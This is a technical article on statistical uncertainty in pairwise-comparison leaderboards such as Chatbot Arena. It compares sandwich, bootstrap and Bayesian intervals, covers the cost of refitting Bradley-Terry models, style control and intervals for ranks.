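Regression software normally reports $H^{-1}$ as the covariance matrix, which is correct when $G = H$. The two are equal in the example, where the Bradley-Terry formula holds and each vote is counted once, with equal weight, as a win or a loss. Leaderboard data meet none of these conditions, though some conditions matter more than others.

In the first section's example, no set of scores can reproduce the preferences. People preferred A to B and B to C by 600 votes to 400 but split evenly between A and C, and the best compromise put A 23 points above B. This misfit barely changes the standard error, which is about 9.0 points using either $H^{-1}$ or the sandwich. Misfit enters $G$ through the squared gap between the observed and fitted win rates, which here is $0.067^2$, or 0.004, compared with a variance of about 0.25 for a single vote.

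The interval describes the fitted model, which can misstate people's preferences. The fit gives A a 53% chance of beating B, although people prefer A 60% of the time, and more votes will not close that gap. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, grants that Bradley-Terry provides confidence intervals for rankings "as long as the underlying model conditions are met".

The sandwich variance does not require the model to be correct. Chiang and colleagues cite classical results by Peter Huber and Halbert White that maximum-likelihood estimates stay approximately normal around the best-fitting scores even when the model is wrong. An interval computed with the sandwich variance therefore keeps its coverage of those scores, which are only the model's closest fit to the human preferences.

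Chiang and colleagues also propose a score that does not assume the Bradley-Terry formula. It averages a model's direct log-odds against the reference model with its log-odds along routes through the other models. When the formula holds, every route gives the same value, and the scores equal the usual ones. When preferences are circular, the scores depend on which model is the reference. In the example with the even split, A's lead over B is zero if B is the reference and 70 points if C is.

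Arena has dealt with some known misfit by adding terms to the statistical model. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and it found that these votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns. In May 2026 it added a coefficient for each bias to the fit. The sandwich formula stays the same, because the new terms are extra columns in $x_t$. Without these terms, the formula would have given intervals of the right width around biased scores.

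Weights cause far larger errors in $H^{-1}$. Suppose A and C had met only 100 times, with the same percentages as before. To make all pairs count equally, the fit gives each of those votes a weight of 10. $H$ is then the same as with 1,000 votes, so $H^{-1}$ again gives a standard error of 9.2 points for A minus B. $G$ contains the squares of the weights, so the sandwich gives the correct figure, 14.7 points. The scale of the weights is also arbitrary. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the scores and the sandwich unchanged but divides the variances in $H^{-1}$ by ten.

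The example also shows that equal weighting reduces precision. An unweighted fit to the same 2,100 votes has a standard error of 10.8 points, and the direct votes between A and B alone would give 11.2. Both are more precise than the weighted fit, even though the second ignores every vote that involves C. However, the weighted scores do not depend on the pairing schedule when the formula fails. Arena observed this loss of precision when it introduced a new weighting scheme in July 2025, as the intervals widened and more models tied.

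### Tied votes

Tied votes can push the error in either direction. Consider two equally strong models with 300 wins each and 400 tied votes. These are the standard errors, in Elo points, that different treatments give for the gap between them:

| Coding of the 1,000 votes | Variance formula | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tied vote as half a win | Inverse Hessian | 11.0 |
| Tied vote as half a win | Sandwich | 8.5 |
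| Every vote as two records | Inverse Hessian | 7.8 |
| Every vote as two records | Sandwich, records treated as independent | 7.8 |
| Every vote as two records | Sandwich, gradients added within each vote | 8.5 |

The correct value is 8.5. A tied vote between equal models has an outcome of ½ and a fitted probability of ½, so its residual is zero and it adds nothing to $G$. $H$ gives it the variance of a coin toss, which makes the first figure too large. Coding every vote as two records makes the standard error too small, for the reason given earlier. The sandwich corrects this only if the program adds the two gradients of each vote before squaring them. Without tied votes, the doubling has a larger effect and would shrink the standard error in the worked example from 9.2 points to 6.5.

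Arena's bootstrap avoided this mistake because its code drew the votes before doubling them, according to Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*.

Half-wins still leave the model unable to predict a tied vote, though such votes make up more than a third of Arena's data. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fit models that give ties a probability of their own. One of them, which Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, adds a threshold $\eta$ that a model must clear to win:

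$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j-\eta)}}.$$

The probability of a tie is one minus the sum of the two win probabilities. For two equal models that tie 40% of the time, the threshold $\eta$ is about 0.85. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary from pair to pair and found that this fitted the votes significantly better. If such a statistical model is correct, its inverse Hessian gives valid standard errors without a correction for ties.

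### The Chatbot Arena interval study

Chiang and colleagues compared the sandwich with the pivot bootstrap in two tests. In the first, they replayed 213,576 historical votes and computed both intervals as the votes accumulated. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and narrower in large ones. The researchers gave the narrower large-sample intervals as their reason for choosing the sandwich.

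The replay is a weak test of coverage. Both methods had 100% coverage because Chiang and colleagues had widened the intervals to hold for all models simultaneously. They also treated the fit to the full dataset as the truth, so the estimates were bound to approach it as the replay neared its end.

In the second test, Chiang and colleagues simulated votes from known scores. For each setting, they drew the models' scores from a beta distribution, generated votes from them, and repeated this 20 times. The intervals, this time without the widening, had coverage close to the nominal level whatever the number of models, and the two methods gave intervals of almost the same width. For a given number of votes, the intervals were wider when there were more models. The main setting placed all scores between 0 and 1 in log-odds, so no model could beat another more than 73% of the time, but the results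 were similar for other distributions and model strengths.

With only twenty trials, the estimated coverage for a single score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points if the true coverage is 95%. Averaging over many models reduces the standard error, though the errors of models in the same trial are not independent. The test could have detected a badly wrong method, but not one whose coverage was 93%.

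The narrower sandwich intervals in large samples are puzzling, since the Newton-step argument implies that the two methods should converge. The difference may come from how the two sets of intervals were widened, because it nearly disappeared in the simulation without widening. It is a weak reason to prefer either method, and better reasons to choose the sandwich are that it needs only one fit and gives the same intervals every time.

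### Choosing pairs adaptively

The same paper proposes a rule for deciding which two models a visitor should see. The probability of showing pair $a$ at vote $t$ is

$$P_t(a)\;\propto\;\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a}}-\sqrt{\frac{\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}}{n_a+1}},$$

where $n_a$ is the number of votes the pair already has and $\hat\Sigma_{t,a,a}$ is the estimated variance of its result. The difference is the amount by which one more vote would shrink the pair's interval. For two pairs with the same variance, the rule is about eight times as likely to choose the one with 100 votes as the one with 400.

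To test the rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to the 213,576 votes and simulated new votes from them. Estimating the win matrix, the table of win probabilities for every pair, to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random pairs, which is 54% more. Estimating the Bradley-Terry scores to a precision of 0.3 took 16,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 17,200 with random pairs, which is 5% more. The larger saving for the win matrix makes sense because the rule targets the matrix, not the scores. Each entry in the matrix also depends on the votes for that pair, so a neglected pair stays uncertain, whereas a model's score also draws on indirect comparisons through other models.

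Choosing pairs adaptively conflicts with the bootstrap's assumption that votes are independent draws from one population, because the pair shown at vote 5,000 depends on the first 4,999 outcomes. A bootstrap replicate resamples the votes without rerunning the selection rule, so it does not imitate the process that produced the data.

This dependence between votes may do little harm in large samples. The variance formula can hold without full independence if each vote's gradient averages zero given everything that came before it. When the Bradley-Terry formula holds, this condition is met whichever pair the rule picks, because the rule picks the pair before the visitor votes. $G$ is then still the correct middle matrix for the sandwich, and the bootstrap also remains correct because it has the same covariance as the sandwich.

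When the formula fails, each vote's weight has to match the probability of selecting that pair at the time of the vote. Chiang and colleagues use these changing probabilities for the win matrix, but their formula for the scores uses one fixed probability per pair. Their theory requires every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection and the probabilities to settle over time. It is hard to see why they would settle on a site that adds several models a week.

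Rules that react to who is winning are riskier, especially in small samples. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as its opponent, and the organisers collect 10 votes, stopping if it has won fewer than five and otherwise continuing to 100. A model that starts badly keeps its low win rate, while one that starts well usually moves back towards 50% as more votes come in. The final win rate therefore averages 44% instead of 50%, and resampling the 10 votes of a model that was stopped early can't reveal the bias. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026) advise caution with their own bootstrap results on two image-compression studies for this reason. One study chose pairs by binary search and the other by expected information gain.

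### Which intervals the leaderboard showed

The paper's statement about deploying the sandwich estimator conflicts with nearly every other record. Chiang and colleagues had announced bootstrap intervals in December 2023. Clayton described the public code when Arena had 138 models and about 1.7 million votes, seven times as many votes as in the paper. The code still drew 100 replicates, used the median as each model's score and took the error bars from the quantiles. This gives a percentile interval, so the code used neither the sandwich estimator nor the paper's pivot bootstrap.

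Other researchers copied the bootstrap. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) cites the Arena paper for its set-up and runs 100 rounds of bootstrapping, as does *SciArena* (2025).

Arena wrote in its changelog on 23 July 2025 that the public site's intervals had "up until now" come from bootstrapping, and that it had moved to a closed form based on the central limit theorem for M-estimators. An M-estimator is any estimate that minimises a sum of losses over the data, and the sandwich is the standard formula for its variance. Arena found the new intervals very close to the bootstrapped ones. The paper's sentence may refer to the intervals in its own analysis, or to a plan that Arena took more than a year to carry out on the site.

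Arena has used the closed form since then. When it changed its ranking method in late 2025, it did not change the scores or their intervals. In December LMArena released Arena-Rank, the package behind all its leaderboards, and noted that nobody had maintained the older public code since the project became a company. The package's sample output from LMArena uses the closed form. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124.07 and a variance of 10.85, and the printed interval, 1117.61 to 1130.53, is the score plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of that variance. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still names Arena-Rank as the ranking pipeline.

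Some descriptions of Arena's method are out of date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (June 2026), for example, still lists bootstrap intervals. Anyone who wants to reproduce an Arena interval has to check its date, because Arena used a percentile bootstrap before 23 July 2025 and a symmetric closed-form interval after it.

### Bayesian intervals for small studies

The bootstrap and the sandwich both rely on large samples, so there is little reason to trust either in a study with a few dozen votes per model. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the problem for benchmarks where each answer is right or wrong. The same mathematics applies to votes between a single pair of models, with a win in place of a correct answer. The researchers drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 datasets of each size for every rate, and computed several kinds of interval. With 100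 observations, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer observations, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage, even with 10,000 replicates.

Two alternatives held up. One is the Wilson interval for a win rate, which for $w$ wins in $n$ votes, with $z=1.96$, is

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left[\,w+\frac{z^2}{2}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\frac{w\,(n-w)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}\,\right].$$

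The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each win rate was before the votes, and uses the votes to update it to a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. With a uniform prior, the posterior after $w$ wins and $l$ losses is a beta distribution with parameters $w+1$ and $l+1$. This method had some advantage over the Wilson interval in the test, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the prior assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average.

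For model D, the methods give these 95% intervals for its lead over B in Elo points:

| Method | D won 16 of 20 | D won all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 50 to 431 | no finite score |
| Percentile bootstrap | about 70 to 530 | no finite score |
| Exact binomial | 44 to 487 | above 277 |
| Wilson | 59 to 423 | above 287 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 57 to 419 | 287 to 1,167 |

In the right-hand column, the Bayesian method gives a usable interval where the bootstrap and the sandwich give none. But its upper limit of 1,167 comes almost entirely from the prior, because 20 straight wins are consistent with either a very strong model or an unbeatable one. A different prior would move that limit by hundreds of points and the lower limit by much less.

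The Wilson and exact intervals work for D only because it has met a single opponent. Once a model has met several, its score depends on theirs, and no equally simple formula exists. A Bayesian fit still works in that case. The analyst puts a prior on every score and draws complete sets of scores from the posterior. The prior pulls scores together as the penalties in the previous section do, but the draws also show the remaining uncertainty.

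Aczel and colleagues extend this approach to voters of uneven reliability. They assume that voter $r$ follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability $q_r$ and otherwise chooses at random, and they estimate $q_r$ together with the scores. In a simulation where all items were equally good, a test at the 99% level should have found a false difference 1% of the time. Their model found one slightly less often than that. A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without voter quality found one only about 0.1% of the time, so that model's intervals were wider than necessary. Two of the three researchers were employees of Mabyduck, which sells such evaluations. Equal items are the easiest case for a prior that pulls scores together, so the simulation does not test how accurate the intervals are for an exceptional newcomer.

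## 2024 to 2025: the cost of refitting and how it was cut

When Arena had about 1.7 million votes on 138 models, its public code took more than 19 minutes to compute 100 bootstrap replicates for one leaderboard. Clayton reduced this to 8 seconds without changing the statistical method. Arena nevertheless gave up the bootstrap in July 2025, calling it sound but computationally intensive. The total computing time is roughly

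$$T \approx L\times B\times c,$$

where $L$ is the number of leaderboards, $B$ the number of replicates for each, and $c$ the time for one fit, including the preparation of its data. Replicates do not depend on each other, so running them on several processor cores at once divides the total by nearly the number of cores.

$L$ is larger than one might expect. By late 2025 Arena had separate leaderboards for eight kinds of task, including text, vision, web development and video, and it divided the text votes further into categories. On 5 November 2025 alone it added one leaderboard for expert-level prompts and eight for occupational fields. Most categories are much smaller than the full dataset. The expert category, for example, contains only 5.5% of all prompts.

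### One row per vote

Hugging Face hosts a copy of Arena's early program. For every replicate, the program drew a full table of $N$ votes and duplicated it, so that a tied vote could count as one win for each side. It then built a matrix with one row per vote in the doubled table and one column per model, and ran scikit-learn's general logistic regression on it.

Only two entries in each row of this matrix are nonzero, but the program stored them all. The matrix would take up about 170 megabytes for the 213,576 votes and 50 models of the 2024 Arena paper, and 3.75 gigabytes for 1.7 million votes and 138 models. More than 98% of the larger matrix would be zeros, and the program would have to rebuild it for every replicate.

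The version that Clayton replaced was less wasteful. It condensed the votes into three tables, which held the wins, ties and losses for each pair of models, and fitted the scores to a matrix of 37,812 rows. But it still drew every replicate from the full table of votes, rebuilt the three tables each time, and filled the matrix with a slow Python loop.

Clayton found that converting the table of votes to another file format and back cut the time from 19 minutes to about 5, probably because the original loading step had scattered the data in memory.

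### From votes to counts

Every vote in which model A beat model B contributes the same term to the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so the fit needs only the number of votes for each combination of pair and outcome. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has three possible outcomes, so 213,576 votes reduce to at most 3,675 counts.

The counts are also enough to draw a replicate. Let $n_1,\dots,n_m$ be the observed counts, which add up to $N$. Drawing $N$ votes with replacement and then counting them gives new counts $k_1,\dots,k_m$ with a multinomial distribution:

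$$(k_1,\dots,k_m)\sim\text{Multinomial}\left(N;\ \frac{n_1}{N},\dots,\frac{n_m}{N}\right).$$

A program can draw these numbers directly instead of resampling individual votes. It prepares the list of pairs and outcomes once, reuses it for every replicate, and changes only the weight $k_r$ of each entry.

The worked example has six counts. The replicate described earlier, which put A 64 points above B and B 80 points above C, is a single draw of those counts. In it, A beat B 594 times and lost 416 times, B beat C 601 times and lost 384 times, and A beat C 702 times and lost 303 times.

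Clayton tried the shortcut of resampling the rows of the condensed table, and the results differed greatly from those of the original method. Resampling rows picks or drops all the votes of one kind together. In the worked example, all 600 of A's wins over B would be missing from a third of the replicates, whereas in a correct bootstrap that count has a standard deviation of only about 22 votes.

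Clayton's program reduced 1.7 million votes to about 22,000 rows, an average of 77 votes per row. It recorded which model was on the left and which was on the right, so 56,718 rows were possible, but most of those combinations never occurred. The reduction also works with weighted votes if the weights depend only on the pair, as they do when a leaderboard gives every pair equal influence.

The saving shrinks as a leaderboard adds models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. With 200 models, there are up to 59,700 counts. With the 427 models on Arena in November 2026, there are up to 272,853, still only about 3% of the 9.2 million votes.

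### Fitting the scores

Once the data are small, the choice of fitting algorithm decides how much time remains. The oldest algorithm is Zermelo's. Write $\pi_i=e^{\theta_i}$ for the strength of model $i$, $W_i$ for its total number of wins and $n_{ij}$ for the number of votes between $i$ and $j$. Zermelo's algorithm starts from any positive strengths and repeats

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

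for every model until the strengths stop changing. Hunter's minorise-maximise algorithm, which replaces the likelihood at each step with a simpler function that lies below it, turns out to be the same iteration.

M. E. J. Newman, in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same equations into

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j u_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,\pi_j}{\sum_j u_{ij}\,w_{ji}},\qquad u_{ij}=\frac{1}{\pi_i+\pi_j},$$

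where $w_{ij}$ is again the number of times $i$ beat $j$. Both iterations reach the same scores. In the worked example, one pass over the three models from equal strengths puts A 90 points above C with Zermelo's iteration and 131 points above C with Newman's. The final value is 141.

Newman counted how many passes each needed before every player's probability of beating an average opponent was within one millionth of its final value:

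| Data | Items | Comparisons | Zermelo | Newman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 |
| Dominance among wolves | 15 | 10,382 | 2,410 | 145 |
| American football plays | 32 | 35,741 | 49 | 15 |
| Survey on politicians | 67 | 76,632 | 54 | 8 |
| Faces judged by age | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 |

The survey, with a few dozen items and about a thousand comparisons for each, most closely resembles a leaderboard. The gain there is sevenfold, far below the hundredfold gain on simulated data. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports gains of roughly 5 to 400 times for a similar iteration on contests between more than two competitors.

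The speed of Newman's iteration depends on updating the models one after another, so that each update uses the new strengths of the models before it. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that the iteration may never converge if all strengths change at once. Suppose we fit only models D and B, both starting at strength 1, and D has 16 wins and 4 losses against B. Updating D first and then B makes D four times as strong as B after one pass, which is correct. If both change at once, D's strength becomes 4 and B's ¼, and the next pass returns both to 1. The estimated gap then alternates between 482 and 0 Elo points and never settles at the correct 241. Programmers could easily make this mistake, since numerical libraries run fastest when they update a whole array in one operation.

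A prior can slow these iterations down. When Newman added one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per player, his algorithm needed 2,200 passes instead of 145 on the wolf data and 6,000 instead of 15 on the football data. This is probably because the votes don't determine the common level of all the scores, so only the weak prior sets it. An analyst who adds a phantom player to keep replicate scores finite may therefore need more computing time.

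Newton's method avoids this slowness by using the curvature of the log-likelihood. In the worked example, starting from equal scores, the first Newton step puts A 135 points above C, and the second is correct to within a tenth of a point. Each step solves a system of equations with one unknown per model, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of models. Newman considers this impractical for large problems, and it would be slow with 9,097 faces. With 427 models, each step takes tens of millions of multiplications, which a current computer can do in a small fraction of a second. Newton's method also produces the matrix used in the sandwich formula.

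Quasi-Newton methods approximate the curvature from successive gradients and so avoid solving the full system. One of them, L-BFGS, is the default solver in scikit-learn's logistic regression, and Clayton used it in his own program.

The original fit is a good starting point for every replicate, because resampling rarely moves the scores far. From there, one Newton step fits the replicate with gaps of 64 and 80 points to within a tenth of a point. This warm start can be misleading when a replicate has no finite fit. If a model won all its resampled votes, a solver that stops after one or two small steps still returns a plausible score for it, with no sign of the problem in the output.

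### What the timings measure

Ustalov (2024), in *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica*, describes a library that does the fitting in Rust, a compiled language. He compared it with the Chatbot Arena code on 1.7 million votes for 129 models, using one processor core and running each program ten times. His results and Clayton's look quite different:

| Test | Old code | New code | Speedup |
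|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton, one fit | 5.1 s | 2.3 s | 2 times |
| Clayton, 100 replicates | over 19 min | 8 s | 140 times |
| Ustalov, one fit | 51.9 s | 1.2 s | 44 times |

Clayton's new program is barely faster for a single fit because it must first condense the votes. It saves time on the bootstrap by condensing them once for all the replicates. If one fit, including this preparation, takes 2.3 seconds and 100 replicates take 8 seconds, each further replicate adds about 0.06 seconds with all cores in use. At that rate, 1,000 replicates would take about a minute, compared with more than three hours before.

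Clayton does not say how much each change contributed. With the file-format fix, the old code took about 5 minutes to run, and the speedup over that is closer to 40 times than 140.

The old code's time for a single fit differed tenfold between the two tests, although their datasets were about the same size. Ustalov used an older desktop processor and may have timed a version with one row per vote, whereas Clayton started from the version with pair tables.

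Preparing the data also takes most of the time in Evalica. In CodSpeed's *Fix the bootstrap results order*, a 2026 benchmark record for the library, a Bradley-Terry fit to about 9,000 crowdsourced comparisons of 59 models takes 10.7 milliseconds. Converting model names to numbers takes 9.7 milliseconds, and counting wins, which includes that conversion, takes 10.3, so the fitting itself accounts for less than half a millisecond. The preparation time may also explain why Ustalov found that the time for every method grew in proportion to the number of votes, up to ten million, even though the fit works on a table whose size depends only on the number of models.

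Evalica's own bootstrap function misses most of this potential time saving. Ustalov designed the library so that users could build the list of model names once and reuse it in every replicate. According to the source code in Evalica's *Utilities*, the function reuses the list, but it resamples individual votes and looks up every name again in each replicate. For the 9,000 comparisons, its default of 1,000 replicates would take about 11 seconds, including less than half a second for the fits.

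The default interval type, the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, adds much more computing time. It is one of the refined methods that DiCiccio and Efron survey, and it shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness. SciPy, the Python library that does the resampling for Evalica, estimates the skewness correction by leaving out one vote at a time and refitting. That means 9,000 more fits for the small dataset. For 1.7 million votes, at 1.2 seconds per fit, the extra fits would take more than three weeks. Working from counts would solve this problem too, because leaving out any one of A's 600 wins over B gives the same fit. The worked example would need six extra fits instead of 3,000.

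Version 0.4.1 also appears to have attached intervals to the wrong models. Its fitting function, shown in Evalica's *Bradley-Terry*, returns the scores sorted from highest to lowest, but its bootstrap function labels them with the models in their original order. An interval would then describe, for example, the second-highest score in each replicate, regardless of which model received it. The title of the change that CodSpeed tested suggests that Ustalov has since corrected this. Evalica 0.4.2 still defaults to 1,000 replicates and the BCa interval.

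The fitting function also doesn't accept starting scores, so every replicate starts from scratch. By default it stops after 100 iterations, but Zermelo's algorithm needed more than that to reach Newman's required precision on three of the five datasets in his table above. A single fit returns its iteration count, so users can check whether it hit the limit, but the bootstrap function keeps only the scores.

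### Style control brings the rows back

The reduction to counts fails as soon as votes on the same pair differ in some way that the model uses. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how far the length and formatting of an answer sway voters and removes that effect from the scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For vote $t$ between models $i$ and $j$, the probability that $i$ wins becomes

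$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\gamma\cdot z_t)}},$$

where $z_t$ holds the differences in style between the two answers and $\gamma$ the estimated effect of each feature.

Li and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then normalise the result. Before normalising, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. Nearly every vote therefore has its own $z_t$ and its own term in the likelihood, so the fit again needs one row per vote. The 213,576 votes require at least 58 times as many rows as before.

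Features with few values add fewer combinations to count. A term for the left-hand position, which Arena added in 2026, at most doubles the number of combinations. Rounding the style features could also help, but less as more features are included. Rounding length alone to 20 levels gives at most 73,500 combinations, about a third of the number of votes, but rounding all four features to 20 levels each gives up to 588 million, so hardly any two votes would share one.

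Some of Clayton's speedups still apply. A program can store the data once, draw only the number of times each vote appears in a replicate, and skip the 37% of votes that don't appear. But if the time per fit grows in proportion to the number of rows, each fit takes about 4.5 seconds instead of his 0.06. For twenty leaderboards of that size with 100 replicates each, the total rises from two minutes to two and a half hours.

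Style control changed the rankings enough to justify a slower fit. When Li and colleagues applied it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. Arena later made style control the default on its main leaderboards. In August 2025, it returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there.

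### How many replicates

A bootstrap interval has two kinds of error. *Statistical Inference* (2016) calls them statistical error, which comes from the limited number of votes, and simulation error, which comes from the limited number of replicates. More computing reduces only the simulation error.

For a percentile interval, the simulation error of an endpoint follows from the usual formula for the error of a sample percentile. If the replicates are normally distributed, its standard deviation, in units of the score's standard error, is

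$$\frac{1}{\varphi(1.96)}\sqrt{\frac{0.025\times 0.975}{B}}\approx\frac{2.67}{\sqrt B},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For the normal interval, the corresponding figure is $1.96/\sqrt{2B}$, or about $1.39/\sqrt B$.

| Replicates | Percentile endpoint | Normal endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A normal interval from 100 replicates is about as stable as a percentile interval from 370. *Statistical Inference* gives the rule of thumb that estimating a standard error rarely takes more than 200 replicates.

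Simulation error has little effect on coverage. If the endpoints of an otherwise exact 95% interval vary independently by 0.27 standard errors, its coverage falls to about 94.2%, compared with 94.9% with 1,000 replicates. *Quantifying Uncertainty* (2024) tests bootstrap methods on means, medians and other simple statistics, and finds that they perform noticeably worse with 10 replicates than with 100 or 1,000.

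The stronger argument for more replicates is that an interval should not change when someone reruns the program. A model with a margin of 21 points has a standard error of about 11, so at $B=100$ each end of its percentile interval would shift by about 3 points from run to run. That can change whether two intervals overlap. Fixing the random seed, as Clayton and the early Arena program did, makes one computation repeatable but does not reduce the error, and the draws change anyway once new votes arrive.

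A stricter standard is based on how many replicates actually lie beyond an endpoint. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* gives a formula for the number of simulations needed to bring an error rate within 10% of its target with 90% probability. For the 2.5% beyond each end of a percentile interval, the formula gives about 10,600 replicates.

The number of bootstrap resamples used in practice ranges from 100 to 10,000. The early Arena program defaulted to 100 for the Bradley-Terry model, while Evalica and the code of another leaderboard on Hugging Face default to 1,000. *GraphForge* (2026), which trains AI agents for office work, uses 10,000. It resamples the outcomes separately within each pair of models, so the number of comparisons per pair stays fixed, and then refits all the scores.

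*GraphForge* also contains a comparison that needs no iterative fitting. Each of three retrained versions of a model is compared only with the original, so its score relative to the original is $400\log_{10}(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is its win rate with ties counted as half-wins. Scoring all three versions in a bootstrap replicate therefore takes three logarithms.

### Arena-Rank

LMArena reports that Arena-Rank, the package it released in December 2025, is more than 30 times faster than the previous public code. It attributes the gain to closed-form intervals, other improvements and JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code and computes derivatives automatically. The package also prepares the data separately from the fitting, so one prepared dataset can be used for many leaderboard variants. LMArena does not say how much each change contributed, what data it used for the comparison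 or how many replicates the old code ran.

Clayton's timings allow a rough guess at how much of the thirtyfold speedup came from dropping the bootstrap. LMArena describes the previous implementation as based on NumPy and SciPy, which fits Clayton's program better than the scikit-learn code he replaced. With his program, going from 100 replicates to a single fit would shorten the computation from 8 seconds to 2.3, a factor of 3.5. On plain votes, JAX and the other changes would then have to account for the remaining factor of eight or nine.

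The split would be different under style control, where each replicate takes almost as long as the original fit. On a machine with four cores, 100 replicates then take about as long as 25 single fits, so dropping the bootstrap could account for most of the thirtyfold speedup. This case matters most for Arena, which recomputes many style-controlled leaderboards as votes and models arrive.

### When the bootstrap is worth its price

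Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid the bootstrap for a plain Bradley-Terry model fitted to counts. A study with four models has at most 18 counts, and a laptop can refit the Bradley-Terry model to them thousands of times in seconds. The choice then depends on what the bootstrap can provide that a formula can't.

The bootstrap makes it easy to change the unit of resampling. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares the research ideas of four language models, first resampled its 1,200 comparisons one by one, then resampled the 200 groups of six comparisons that shared the same literature and proposals. With 10,000 replicates each, resampling by group gave intervals 11% to 27% wider, though the ranking stayed the same in every replicate. A program can still save computation by storing the outcome counts for each group and adding up those of the groups it draws.

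Refitting is also used for results that depend on the scores in a complicated way, such as the chance that a model ranks first, but even then it may be unnecessary. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of visual creativity in text-only models, draws complete sets of scores from a normal distribution centred on the original fit, with the estimated covariance matrix, and counts how often each model takes each rank. Thousands of these draws take less computation than a few refits. But they are only as good as the normal approximation, so refitting is safer for a model like D, which has four losses.

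Refitting can also repeat steps that come before the fit, such as choosing a penalty by cross-validation, whereas a formula-based interval treats the chosen penalty as fixed. Some steps do not work correctly on resampled data. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes it keeps for its most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. If this filter were rerun on a bootstrap replicate, it would count the copies created by resampling as repeated prompts.

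The bootstrap is also useful for checking a formula and the code that implements it, and Arena used it this way before switching to the formula. The check takes one long run each time the method changes, so even a slow bootstrap is practical. It would expose a mistake such as counting every vote twice in the formula.

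## 2025 to 2026: from intervals for scores to intervals for ranks

In November 2025, Arena began publishing a rank spread beside each model's score. It derives the spread from its existing score intervals by checking which overlap. Statisticians have also developed intervals with a stated coverage for the rank itself, and in 2026 several groups applied them to Arena's votes.

### Why a rank is harder than a score

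Ranks change in jumps, even though scores change smoothly with the votes. If A's true score is a tenth of a point above B's, A ranks first and B second, but if it is a tenth of a point below, they swap places. Arena could hardly collect enough votes to tell these two cases apart. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) give these jumps as the reason inference about ranks is difficult.

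A model's rank also depends on every other model. If a new model enters the worked example at 1040, between A and B, B drops to third and C to fourth, even though neither has become weaker.

### The approximate rank of 2024 and the rank spread of 2025

Write $L_m$ and $U_m$ for the lower and upper ends of model $m$'s score interval. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues gave each model the approximate rank

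$$R_m = 1+\#\{k\neq m : L_k > U_m\},$$

which counts only the models whose whole interval lies above that of $m$. If all the intervals contain their true scores at once with 95% probability, then with the same probability no model gets a rank worse than its true one. The guarantee is one-sided, since it allows ranks that are too good. It also favours uncertain models. Of two models with the same score, the one with fewer votes has the wider interval, which reaches higher, so fewer models lie clearly above it.

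Chiang and colleagues used a chi-squared region, an ellipsoid around the estimated scores, to make all the intervals hold at once. With 50 models, the intervals that enclose such a region extend 8.1 standard errors to each side, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. The region is so large because it covers every weighted combination of the scores, including thousands that are of no interest to readers. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of intervals, needs only 3.3 standard errors. Chiang and colleagues called a correction "technically required" for ranks, but they also reported the ordinary intervals because their correction was so conservative.

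The rank spread adds the missing side. Arena defines the best and worst ranks as

$$\text{best}_m = 1+\#\{k\neq m : L_k > U_m\},\qquad \text{worst}_m = 1+\#\{k\neq m : U_k > L_m\}.$$

Arena's announcement omits the condition $k\neq m$ from the second formula. Since the upper end of a model's interval always exceeds the lower end, the printed formula, taken literally, would make every worst rank one place too low.

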